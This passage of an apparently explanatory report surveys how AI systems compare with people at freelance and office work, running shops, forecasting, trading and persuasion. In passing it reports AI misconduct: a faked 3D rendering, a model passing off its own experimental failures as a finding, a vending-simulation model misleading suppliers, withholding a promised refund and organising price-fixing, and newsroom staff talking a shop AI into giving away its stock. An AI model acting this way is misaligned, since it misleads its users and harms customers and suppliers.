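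Fable 5 could spend up to $150 on each project. If it always spent the full amount, each acceptable result would cost $150/0.158, or about $950, which is more than the average freelancer charged. A client could pay much less per acceptable result by using the model only for the kinds of project it usually completes.

She would still have to check the work carefully. For one bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 made a crude 3D model, then used an image generator to produce an attractive picture that didn't come from the 3D model. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge, which passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges passed only 6.25%. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice this kind of fake, and AI judges are bad at operating the necessary programs for the same reasons AI workers are.

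RLI compares AI systems with specialists doing their own kind of work. A jewellery designer who attempted all 240 projects would fail most of them, because she probably can't arrange music or animate an advertisement. Nobody has given the whole test to one person, but a system that passes 15.8% of such varied projects may already do better across the full range than almost any individual, even though it does worse than the right specialist on most of them.

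### Office tasks

OpenAI's GDPval covers a larger part of the economy. OpenAI started with the nine industries that contribute most to US GDP, chose 44 occupations in which people do much of their work on computers, and had professionals write 30 tasks for each occupation. In one task, an account manager prepares a price quotation for a medical equipment customer. Experts compare a model's work with a professional's and choose the better one or call it a tie.

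APEX-Agents, from the company Mercor, has 480 tasks in investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. In one task, the system must decide whether the information exposed in a data breach counts as personal data under European law. It has to find the relevant documents among files about another client and privacy laws from other places.

Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, compared the three tests in February 2026.

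| Test | Kind of work | Average human time | How graders decide | Best score, February 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RLI | Freelance projects, mostly visual or audio | 29 hours | People judge whether the work is at least as good as a professional's | 4% |
| APEX-Agents | Banking, consulting and law | 2 hours | An AI model checks the answer against a list of facts | 30% |
| GDPval | 44 occupations, mostly research and writing | 7 hours | Experts compare the work with a professional's | 74% |

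The best GDPval score also rose quickly, from about 48% in September 2025 to 74% with GPT-5.2 Pro. The experts preferred GPT-5.2 Pro's work in 60% of cases and considered it equal in another 14%.

Task length doesn't explain why the scores differ so much. APEX-Agents has the shortest tasks, yet models did far worse on it than on GDPval. Within RLI, models don't fail more often on projects that took people longer, so time horizons are a poor way to summarise its results.

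The form of the work probably matters more. GDPval's tasks mainly involve writing documents, which language models do well, and they include only the information needed. RLI's tasks involve producing pictures, sound and 3D models, often with complicated graphical software. APEX-Agents' tasks mostly require text, but their files contain a lot of irrelevant material, and the benchmark's designers used AI to help make the tasks harder. Brand and Burnham also suspect that its scaffold lowers models' performance by giving them 79 unfamiliar tools to manage.

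Some of these obstacles are shrinking. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, from September 2026, reports that the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating computer programs, and took about 40 minutes per task. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes per task.

### What self-contained tasks leave out

In all three tests, the system gets one set of instructions and produces one result. A real client might ask for "something fresher" and realise what she wanted only after seeing a first draft she dislikes. Brand and Burnham point out that the tests also leave out the policies, processes and strategy that an employee must keep in mind. For example, a price quote may be calculated correctly but include a discount that the company promised another customer it would never give.

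The designers also remove confidential and personal information, which can simplify the material. Some GDPval tasks have become easier over time. One asks for an analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025 as if that period were still in the future, but a model with web access can now look up what happened.

Brand and Burnham therefore expect high-scoring models to change jobs more than eliminate them. Suppose a professional takes seven hours to write a report and one hour to check an AI version. If 74% of the AI versions are usable and she rewrites the rest from scratch, each report takes her an average of 1 + 0.26 × 7, or about 2.8 hours. This saves her about 60% of her time, provided she can recognise the bad reports.

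Newer tests are meant to fill some of these gaps. ORGWorld puts agents through simulated nine-hour workdays in which their responsibilities change and they have to follow an organisation's rules. According to EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, while 13 of the 18 models completed less than 20%. The best models can therefore do much more than isolated tasks, but an employee who failed three days in ten would need a lot of supervision.

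The choice of occupations also affects what a score means. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, criticise GDPval for choosing fields by their share of GDP. Their own test, on which GPT-6.2 Astra came first in November 2026, has 206 tasks in fields where they expect the most capable models to be most valuable, such as chip design, law and quantitative trading. Choosing fields this way is sensible for tracking the best models, but the test deliberately omits government and real estate, so it can't show how much of the whole economy's work AI could do.

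### An employer tests AI on its own work

Epoch AI has an advantage over most test designers because it can give models its own staff's work and judge the results by the same standards. Epoch researcher Anson Ho tried this in February 2026 for *How close is AI to taking my job*, and the models failed all his tasks. In October, Epoch gave six models 11 tasks, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

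Graders marked AI models' work on Epoch's tasks against the requirements for a human employee, with 100% meaning that Epoch could safely automate the task. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. They warn that this doesn't mean AI is 65% of the way to automation, since the models may have met the easier requirements. Epoch would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision.

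One of GPT-6 Astra's mistakes shows why the missing requirements matter. In a pilot experiment on other models, it limited their output so tightly that 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then presented these failures as an important discovery about the models' abilities. Most of the work may have been fine, but anyone who trusted the conclusion would have been badly misled.

No model met the employee standard on any task in the November round that Hong reported. Fable 5.2 averaged about 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly equal on Epoch's general capability index. Two Claude models reached the level Epoch expects of a contractor when analysing a data centre. In research, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, which makes it harder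 for them to improve by criticising their own work.

These results understate progress in one respect. Hong and colleagues removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that work. If Epoch keeps removing tasks once models can do them, AI will always look unready on the tasks that remain.

Few adults could meet the employee standard. Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School, makes a more generous comparison in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026). He calls the model "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, but says this definition leaves out most jobs, where using a computer is only one task among many.

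### When a model runs the business

In February 2025 Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI systems by putting them in charge of businesses, released Vending-Bench, a simulation in which an AI model starts with $500 and a vending machine. The model emails suppliers, orders stock, sets prices and pays a $2 daily fee. Each step is easy, so the main difficulty is to keep acting sensibly for months of simulated time.

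Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of about $2,200 over five runs, while the one person who tried the simulation finished with $844. But Claude's worst run ended with less money than it started with. Models often went wrong after assuming a delivery had arrived when it hadn't. In one run, Claude decided the business had closed and reported the continuing $2 fee to the FBI.

A harder version followed in November 2025, with dishonest suppliers and a full simulated year of trading. Gemini 3 Pro turned $500 into an average of about $5,500, and in February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 reached about $8,000. Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could earn $63,000. Opus 4.6 made some of its money by misleading suppliers and promising a customer a refund it didn't pay. When several models competed, it organised a price-fixing agreement. The simulated bank balance doesn't include the fines or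 lost customers that such behaviour could bring.

In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small but real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The model went by the name Claudius, and people stocked the shelves for it. The shop's funds fell from about $1,000 to less than $800. Claudius sold metal cubes for less than it had paid and ignored an offer of $100 for drinks that cost $15. It also gave a discount to Anthropic employees, who were nearly all of its customers. At one point it told customers it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer.

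By December 2025, newer models and better tools had mostly ended the weeks of losses, and the business had expanded to New York and London. Anthropic found that making Claudius follow procedures, such as checking costs and delivery times before quoting a price, was one of the most useful changes. A second agent, acting as chief executive, helped less because it approved most of the requests for leniency that reached it. Claudius also nearly agreed to a contract for future deliveries of onions, a type of contract that American law has banned since 1958.

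Customers who try to exploit the shop make the job much harder. Journalists at the *Wall Street Journal* ran a version of the shop in their newsroom in late 2025 and persuaded the AI to give away nearly all the stock, including a PlayStation. The shop ended more than $1,000 in debt. Developers train models to be helpful assistants, and that helpfulness loses money when a model runs a shop.

Andon Labs has since given a version of Claude a public shop in San Francisco with human staff. Employment Practices Solutions' *What Happens When AI is in Charge?* (2026) reports that Claude fired a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. It was slow to act because the employee handbook had disappeared from its working memory. Most human managers would probably have remembered that the handbook existed, even if they couldn't recite it.

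These experiments suggest that within about a year, models went from losing money on simple trades to making small profits. The models also had more and more help from tools, procedures and people, which accounts for part of the improvement.

### Why a job is more than its tasks

In 2016, Hinton told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten. His reasoning was plausible, since radiologists look for patterns in images and neural networks were improving at this very quickly.

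The next year, a team at Stanford built a network that outperformed four radiologists at detecting pneumonia on chest X-rays. But pneumonia is only one of many things a radiologist looks for. And when John Zech and colleagues tested similar networks in 2018, the networks did significantly worse on X-rays from other hospitals in three of five comparisons.

Demand for radiologists grew. The writer Deena Mousa reported in *Works in Progress* in 2025 that American training programmes had offered a record 1,208 places that year, and that radiologists earned an average of $520,000, 48% more than in 2015. Hinton told the *New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly in 2016, that he had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

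Mousa cites a study in which radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. They also talk to patients and other doctors, supervise scans and teach. If AI did all the interpretation instantly, each radiologist could handle about 1.56 times as many patients (1/(1 − 0.36)). If the number of patients stayed the same, hospitals would need 36% fewer radiologists. But if cheaper and faster scans led doctors to order twice as many, hospitals would need 28% more radiologists.

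The forecast looks better if it is only about reading images. In a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening with more than 80,000 women, AI helped decide which scans needed two radiologists and marked suspicious areas. By 2023, it had cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%, and they had found at least as many cancers as without it. AI took over much of one task, but radiologists still did the rest of the job and remained legally responsible for the diagnosis.

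Part of the difficulty is that the tasks in a job depend on one another, which makes them hard to separate, as Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* argues. For example, a human assistant may take two minutes to answer an email because she spent an hour in yesterday's meeting. Someone who hands only the email to an AI system has to explain the meeting first, which could easily take longer than writing the reply.

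This protects jobs less when people do them entirely on computers. Nobody has to explain anything to a system that can attend the meeting, read every earlier message and remember both. Radiology shows that a forecast about a task can be wrong about the whole job, but it doesn't show that every job contains something AI can't learn.

### Beating a worker and beating a firm

There is now a lot of evidence on whether AI can outperform workers at defined tasks. GDPval and RLI together include more than 1,500 tasks on which judges have compared AI work directly with a professional's. By February 2026, the best models were matching or beating experienced professionals most of the time on ordinary written tasks, but in July they still lost to specialists on freelance design and media projects. Most adults would also lose to those specialists, so AI is probably better than most people at most of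 the computer work in these tests.

There is much less evidence on managing a firm. The most direct comparison with people was a simulation of the car industry that Hamza Mudassir and colleagues described in *Harvard Business Review* in 2024. Its 344 human players included students and senior bank executives. GPT-4o beat the best of them on most measures, such as profit, but the simulated board dismissed it sooner because it handled sudden shocks badly. GPT-4o is now very old, and a current model might cope better. Even so, success in the simulation might not carry over to a real firm, because the simulated customers and rivals follow rules the designers set.

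The real shops had no human-run shop for comparison. A $200 loss in the first month doesn't prove that an AI manager is worse than most people, since about a fifth of new American businesses close within a year. A profit wouldn't prove much either, especially when the customers work for the company that made the AI.

Luck affects profits, so a fair comparison needs many shops. Suppose the profit margins of similar shops have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and AI managers raise the average margin by five points. By a common rule of thumb, an experiment needs about 16 × (20/5)² = 256 shops in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Andon Labs and Anthropic have run only a handful of shops.

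Running a large company can also involve building factories, negotiating with unions and fending off large competitors that want to drive it out of business, none of which a shop with a few hundred products has to do. An established firm also has customers, patents and credit that a rival can't acquire through better decisions alone. An AI system could therefore manage better than most people and still lose for years to an established company with mediocre managers.

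## Forecasting and financial markets

A forecast can come with a date on which anyone can check it, whereas it can take years to find out whether a company's strategy was any good. Questions about the future are also unusually clean tests of AI because the answers can't be in a model's training data. In finance, an investor gains from even an accurate forecast only if it is better than the market price, which already reflects other people's expectations.

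### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a forecaster says there is an 80% chance that a central bank will cut interest rates. Her score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the bank cuts them and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

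Forecasters do best under this rule by saying what they believe. If the true chance is 80%, a forecaster who says 80% will average 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16, while one who exaggerates to 100% will average a worse 0.20.

ForecastBench, a continuing test of AI forecasters, uses an index of 100 × (1 − √*B*), where *B* is the Brier score adjusted for the difficulty of the questions. Perfect foresight scores 100, and constant guesses of 50% score about 50. *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) gives recent results. Superforecasters, people with unusually good records, score 68.9, which is closer to the score for guessing than to perfect foresight. The best specialised AI system scores 68.8, ordinary people average 62.8, and language models with no special preparation score a little over 61.

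### Level with the professionals

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems had probably caught up with superforecasters. The leading system, from a company called Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, and discards what is irrelevant or out of date. Several models then make forecasts, and another model reviews their reasoning and produces the final forecast.

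Half of ForecastBench's questions come from data series, such as share prices or records of armed conflict. AI had matched superforecasters on these by May, which isn't surprising, since computers are good at looking up how often something has happened before. The other half come from prediction markets and similar sites, and often concern one-off events. In July, Cassi's system became the first to rank above the typical superforecaster on those too, although the difference was small enough to be luck.

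A serious weakness of the comparison is that the superforecasters answered their questions in July 2024, while the AI systems are answering different ones now. The Forecasting Research Institute adjusts for difficulty but acknowledges that the adjustment becomes less reliable with time, and it planned a new round with human forecasters for autumn 2026. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone and had little chance to update their forecasts. Good Judgment sells their predictions, so it has an interest in the result, but randomised experiments support its claim that superforecasters do better in teams.

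The forecasting site Metaculus avoids the problem by giving professionals and AI systems ("bots") the same questions at the same time. For the summer 2026 tournament, it compared a team of ten professionals with a team of the ten best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the bot team's average score per question relative to the professionals. A negative score means the professionals won.

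| Season | Bot team's score against professionals |
| --- | --- |
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

Metaculus scores forecasts on a logarithmic scale. On a yes-or-no question, a 20-point gap means roughly that the professionals gave the true outcome a 61% chance when the bots gave it 50%. With a gap of 0.26 points, the professionals would have given it about 50.1%. The summer gap has a *p*-value of 0.935, so two equally good teams would differ by at least this much about 94% of the time.

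Individual results still favour people slightly. Four of the ten professionals finished above every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine the season before. Only the best bots are close to the professionals, since a team of all 274 bots lost by about 12 points per question.

The forecaster Robert de Neufville, who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, wrote in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) explains why he changed his mind. He still thinks AI has worse judgement than people, but he now believes forecasters often rely on judgement only because proper research would take too long. An AI system can do a week of his research in half an hour. For one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic.

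### Whether people are near the ceiling

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, and so far this has held. Neither ForecastBench nor the Metaculus tournaments have found AI significantly ahead of skilled forecasters, though both include many questions unrelated to geopolitics.

A tie between bots and people is only weak evidence for the view that people are close to the ceiling, because bots that were about to overtake people would also be level with them at some point. If people are near the ceiling, the bots' scores should now level off. The bot team gained almost 19 points between the second quarter of 2025 and spring 2026 but only one more by the summer, a change too small to distinguish from chance.

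Future tournaments should be able to settle this. Scott Alexander guessed that when experts give an event a 50% chance and it happens, the best possible AI would have given it 54% to 62%, a lead of roughly 8 to 22 points on Metaculus's scale. Bots have lost by that much before, and the difference was clear in the results.

The professionals are also difficult to beat fairly, because top forecasters already use AI for research. If AI helps them as much as it helps the bots, both could improve without either pulling ahead. The best AI systems are clearly ahead of most people, who don't forecast for a living. They also cost much less than a team of experts. Astral Codex Ten describes how Alexander asked one system whether Americans would catch half as many colds by 2040. It consulted 212 sources and answered within five minutes for $8.

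Conditional questions, such as how a particular election result would change the chance of a stock market crash, remain harder for AI. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute found that models did significantly worse on them. These questions are especially useful to governments and investors, who want to know what would happen if they took a particular action. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that experts expect AI to improve gradually on conditional questions but still put it behind top superforecasters.

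Both people and machines are also weak at forecasting AI progress. In the summer of 2026, according to Alexander, leading human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem, such as the Riemann hypothesis, that year.

### Why a good forecast may earn nothing

Suppose a prediction market sells a contract that pays $1 if a bill becomes law, and the price is 70 cents. A forecaster who correctly puts the chance at 70% can expect to make nothing by buying it. If the true chance is 75% and only she knows it, she can expect to make 5 cents on each contract, less fees. Her profit depends on how far her forecast is from the price, and on whether she or the market is right.

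An AI system that takes its forecast from the market can be very accurate and earn nothing. Good Judgment describes a test in which the *Financial Times* compared an AI system with the market on decisions by the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. The AI was only as accurate as the market, and in explaining one forecast, it wrote that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers".

ForecastBench's results suggest that this is common. On market questions, both the superforecasters and many AI systems received a recent market price along with the question. In *The Copier Line* (2026), the pseudonymous analyst Dominus compared 527 sets of forecasts with the market price on the day the forecasts were due. Of these, 442 were significantly less accurate than the price. None was significantly more accurate after Dominus allowed for the number of tests, since a few of 527 forecasters will look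 good by luck. The standard is demanding because the price given in the question was ten days older.

The superforecasters and Cassi's system came closest. Each appears to have beaten the market if tested alone, and testing them alone is reasonable because other people had singled them out before Dominus did the analysis. The superforecasters' average Brier score was 0.083, compared with 0.100 for the market, but on only 57 questions.

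ForecastBench also tested its own basic models, which had no research tools, on the same questions with and without the market price. By Dominus's calculation, their typical index on market questions was 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. They would have scored about 70.9 by submitting the price unchanged, so their reasoning made their forecasts worse than the price alone.

Stock prices are probably even harder to beat, because investors have much more money at stake. But prices can't contain all information, as the economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz showed in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980). Information costs money to gather. If prices contained all of it, anyone who paid for research would do no better than someone who just looked at the price, so nobody would pay, and the information would never get into prices. Prices must therefore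 stay wrong by enough for investors to recover what they spend on research.

In their model, traders keep paying for information until the extra gain just covers the cost. Random trades, such as sales by people who need cash, prevent everyone else from inferring that information from the price.

Cheap AI would lower both the cost of research and the profit it can earn. Suppose the mispricing in a group of shares is worth $10 million a year, and finding it costs each firm $1 million. If firms share the gains equally, up to ten can do the research without losing money. If AI cuts the cost to $100,000, up to a hundred can, and with that many, each earns just $100,000 before costs. The $10 million would probably shrink too, because more informed trading pushes prices closer to their correct values. The first firm with a better system could make a lot of money, but only for as long as it stayed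 ahead of its rivals.

### Separating skill from a rising market

Anyone who owns shares tends to make money when the market rises. To judge a trader's skill, investors compare her return with what she would have earned just for taking the same amount of market risk. The simplest version is

*r* − *r*_f = *α* + *β*(*r*_m − *r*_f) + *ε*,

where *r* is the portfolio's return, *r*_m is the market's, and *r*_f is the return on a safe investment such as short-term government debt. Beta, *β*, measures how strongly the portfolio moves with the market. Alpha, *α*, is the average return that market risk doesn't explain, and *ε* is the random part.

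Suppose a portfolio gains 30% in a year when the market gains 24% and government debt pays 4%. If its beta is 1.3, market risk accounts for 4% + 1.3 × (24% − 4%) = 30%, so its alpha is zero. The trader could have had the same return by borrowing a little money and investing everything in an index fund, which holds the whole market. In a year when the market fell by 20%, the same portfolio would lose about 27%.

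Researchers usually remove other well-known sources of return. For example, stocks of small companies, or stocks that have recently done well, may rise together for a while, and a trader who holds many of them will do well even if she chose among them at random.

### How a model can remember the future

The cheapest way to test a trading system is a backtest, which replays past prices and lets the system trade without access to later ones. But a language model's training data can include years of market news, so the model may already contain information about what came next. In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, Wang (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Luna how individual shares had moved during periods of 2022, without giving it any data. It got the direction right 75% of the time, compared with 53% for always guessing the more common direction. The correlation between its ranking of the shares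 and the true ranking was 0.69, where 1 is perfect. For periods after its training data ended, the correlation fell to 0.25, which could easily be chance.

Names alone can be enough to make a model recall what it read in training. In a Chinese experiment reported in *From Knowing to Doing* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a model that had received only prices and trading volumes, with names and dates, recommended one share as a "defensive blue-chip", a description it could only have known from training. When the researchers hid the names and dates but kept the numbers, the model declined to trade in all 25 trials.

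Many backtests match news to prices by date, which can also leak future information. A report published at five past four, for example, appears to have been available when the market closed at four. Wang tested a simple rule that bought a share after good company news and bet against it after bad news. The rule gained 0.32% per trade when Wang matched news by date, but lost 0.07% when Wang released each headline at its actual time and traded at the next opening price.

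### What the trading studies found

KTD-FIN, a benchmark that Zhu and colleagues published in May 2026, hides company names and dates to stop models from relying on memory. Ten leading models traded shares in large Chinese companies with simulated money, using data from January 2024 to April 2026. When other models tried to work out the hidden details, the best one identified both the share and the approximate date only 1.5% of the time, even with five guesses at the share.

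Five of the ten models beat the index, which rose 37%. The best, Qwen3.6-Plus, gained 85% in its median run. But almost none of the models' gains came from choosing the right shares, as these averages across runs show.

| Model | Market | Style, such as recent winners | Choice of shares | Total return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | +41.8% | +29.2% | −0.7% | +70.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +35.0% | +16.6% | +0.2% | +51.8% |
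| GPT-5.5 | +40.0% | +11.8% | −14.9% | +36.9% |
| Kimi K2.6 | +32.1% | +22.0% | −77.8% | −23.7% |

Opus 4.7 was the only model whose choice of shares didn't cost it money. A small conventional program trained on older price data gained 87%, slightly more than Qwen. But the models received only prices and volumes, so the experiment doesn't show how well they would do with company accounts or news.

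Wang's November 2026 benchmark does include news. Six models chose among 56 large American companies in three periods: the 2020 crash and recovery, the falling market of 2022, and the rising market of 2026. None of the 91 runs had a statistically significant alpha, and the average alpha was −2.3% a year. The models tended to choose shares with good news, but two of them earned about as much when Wang removed the headlines. Replacing each chosen share with a random one from the same industry also made little difference to returns.

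The models also sold shares as the market fell in early 2020. At the February peak they had 69% of their money in shares on average, but by the low point in March they had only 14%, and they then missed much of the recovery. These were small and medium-sized models, so the strongest ones of late 2026 might do better. An advantage is also harder to find in large American companies than in most other investments, because so many professionals study them.

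Options are more complicated. An option gives its owner the right to buy or sell something at a fixed price until a certain date, so its value depends on how far and how soon the price moves. *LiveOption* (Luo, Li and colleagues, September 2026) tested eight models on data from 2025. One task was to bet on company earnings reports, and another was to trade options that expired the same day. Every model's median return was negative in both.

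A negative median return doesn't necessarily mean that an options buyer loses money overall, because an occasional large gain can outweigh many small losses. The average returns are therefore more informative, but nearly all were too close to zero to distinguish from luck. Three models had slightly positive average returns in same-day trading, but realistic trading costs eliminated these gains.

In the third task, the models used options to protect a portfolio or earn extra income from it. In 15 of 16 comparisons, they earned less than they would have by holding the shares. Protection normally costs money, though, and seven of the eight models reduced the portfolio's largest fall when asked to protect it.

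### Contests in live markets

Live trading avoids the problem of leaks because future prices can't be in a model's training data. The best-known contest is Alpha Arena, which the start-up Nof1 began in October 2025 with real money. Six models each received $10,000 to trade cryptocurrency contracts and could borrow to increase their bets. After just over two weeks, Qwen3 Max was up about 22% and DeepSeek about 5%. The other four had lost between roughly 30% and 63%, with GPT-5 last. In a second round, on American shares, only an early version of xAI's Grok 4.20 made money overall, gaining about 12% in two weeks.

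When traders use borrowed money, a small price movement can decide such a contest. A trader who bets ten times her stake loses half of it if the price moves 5% against her. We can learn a lot about how much risk a model takes from two weeks of such trading, but very little about whether it can predict prices.

*Evaluating Investment Logic in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) reports a seven-week investment contest with simulated money that began in November 2025. DeepSeek-V3 gained 14.2%, the American market about 4.3% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 0.7%, while GPT-5 lost 1.0%. Two funds associated with the well-known investors Bill Miller and Cathie Wood gained about 10% and 8%. Jiang and colleagues conclude that models with better general test scores are not better investors, and that human experts have an insight the models lack. Seven weeks is much too short to support either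 conclusion. In Wang's experiment, two runs of the same model over the same period differed by an average of 5.2 percentage points when only the random seed changed.

### How long a record has to be

If a trader's luck in one year doesn't affect the next, the uncertainty in her average alpha shrinks with the square root of the number of years. In Wang's runs, the standard error after one year was about 7.2 percentage points. After *T* years it would be 7.2/√*T*. By the usual rule, alpha has to be about twice its standard error to count as evidence of skill, so a trader with a true alpha of *α* percentage points a year typically needs

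*T* = (2 × 7.2/*α*)² years.

An alpha of 5 points would take about eight years to detect. An alpha of 2 points would take 52 years, which is longer than most careers, and one of 25 points would take about four months. A riskier portfolio would need longer because its returns vary more.

Even a long trading record is weaker evidence of skill if many people tried to build one. Among a thousand traders with no skill, about 23 will have results more than two standard errors above zero by luck, and they are the most likely to talk about their results. AI makes this worse because a developer can test a thousand trading systems in an afternoon and report only the best.

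### Firms that report beating markets

Some AI forecasting companies say they are making a lot of money. Preseen says it turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi. FutureSearch says it is beating the stock market by 25% with a market-neutral portfolio, meaning one designed not to rise and fall with the market. Astral Codex Ten reported both claims in July 2026 and accepted them, but neither comes with an audited record.

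The Kalshi claim would be hard to explain by luck. A gambler who bets at fair prices with no special knowledge can't expect to gain, whatever system she uses, so her chance of ever multiplying her money by *X* is at most 1 in *X*. Turning $35 into $2 million means multiplying it by about 57,000, so her chance would be at most 1 in 57,000. If fifty AI companies had tried, the chance that any of them would succeed by luck would still be less than 1 in 1,000.

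This calculation assumes that the $35 was all the money that went in and that there weren't many other accounts that lost theirs. Only the company knows whether both are true. If the claim is accurate, it is good evidence that an AI system found real mistakes in prediction-market prices in late 2025 and early 2026. Those markets are small and attract many amateurs, so the same system might find far fewer mistakes in share prices.

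The stock market claim is harder to judge. By the same rule, a trader with no skill could have up to an 80% chance of being 25% ahead at some point if she took enough risk. A 25% gain would be impressive if it were steady but might mean little otherwise, and Astral Codex Ten doesn't say how long the record is or how much it varied. FutureSearch also reports similar success on prediction markets, which makes luck a less likely explanation.

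The most convincing record of trading by computer is that of Renaissance Technologies' Medallion fund, which long predates language models. The firm, founded by the mathematician Jim Simons, uses statistical programs to find small patterns in prices. According to Gregory Zuckerman's 2019 book *The Man Who Solved the Market*, the fund averaged about 66% a year before fees from 1988 to 2018. Thirty years at that rate can't plausibly be luck. But hundreds of people, many of them scientists, built and maintained the programs, so Medallion shows what an organisation can do with machines rather than what one digital system can do alone. The firm also limits the fund's size, because larger trades would move prices and use up the advantage.

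### Beating the market and beating other investors

An AI's failure to beat the market is weak evidence that it invests worse than people, because most people fail too. All investors together own the market, so before costs their average return must equal the market's. Anyone who beats it does so at someone else's expense. After costs, the average active investor must trail the market.

S&P Dow Jones Indices, which compares professionally managed funds with the market every year, has found that close to nine in ten American funds that choose among large companies do worse than the S&P 500 over 15 years. Amateurs can do much worse. The economists Brad Barber and Terrance Odean studied 66,000 American households and found that those who traded most earned 11.4% a year from 1991 to 1996, while the market returned 17.9%.

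Nobody has compared the models in these studies with a large group of ordinary investors trading on the same days, so it is unclear whether the models trade better or worse than most people. However, a system that put its client's savings into a cheap index fund and left them there would probably outperform most professional fund managers over 15 years without forecasting anything.

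## Politics: persuasion, negotiation and strategy

Politicians have to persuade individuals, bargain with people who want something different, plan against rivals, and build coalitions that last for years. Researchers know by far the most about how well AI persuades, because experiments on it have involved more than 100,000 people. Tests of bargaining and planning mostly use simulations and board games, and many pit AI models only against each other. There is almost no evidence on whether an AI system can hold a coalition together.

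### AI against trained persuaders

The best comparison with skilled people is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026), which reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. The researchers registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to report only the favourable results.

In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. Nobody told them which kind of partner they had. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic, and the researchers counted only the change in agreement beyond this group's change.

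The human persuaders included the 87 best performers from a contest among 1,154 members of the public, 56 elite debaters, and professional canvassers. The debaters, four of them world champions, chose the policies by vote and researched them in advance. The canvassers had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. Each of these groups competed for prizes of up to £1,000, and the contest winners and debaters also earned a bonus based on how well they did compared with AI.

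| Human persuaders | Pay and preparation | Change in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 132 members of the public | £12 an hour, no preparation | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 contest winners | £24 an hour, 3 hours' practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | £30 an hour, 8 hours' paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | £30 an hour, 8 more hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |
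| 19 professional canvassers | £140 an hour, a week's notice | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AI systems, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, shifted people's views by 13 to 14 points. No debater or member of the public did better than the AI average. Among participants who initially opposed a policy, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to a person, depending on which group that person came from.

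The coaching tool let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and read what the AI would have written at any point. After using it, they wrote longer messages and made more factual claims, but their results improved so little that the gain could have been chance.

### Where the advantage comes from

The debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took about 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did exactly as well as the coached debaters, with a margin of error of under two points.

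Much of the AI's advantage seems to come from how many claims it can fit into a conversation. It made about 37 checkable claims without the limits and about 12 with them. Across the groups of people and AI systems, the average number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasion. The number of *accurate* claims explained less, and participants were almost completely unable to tell when their partner was making inaccurate ones.

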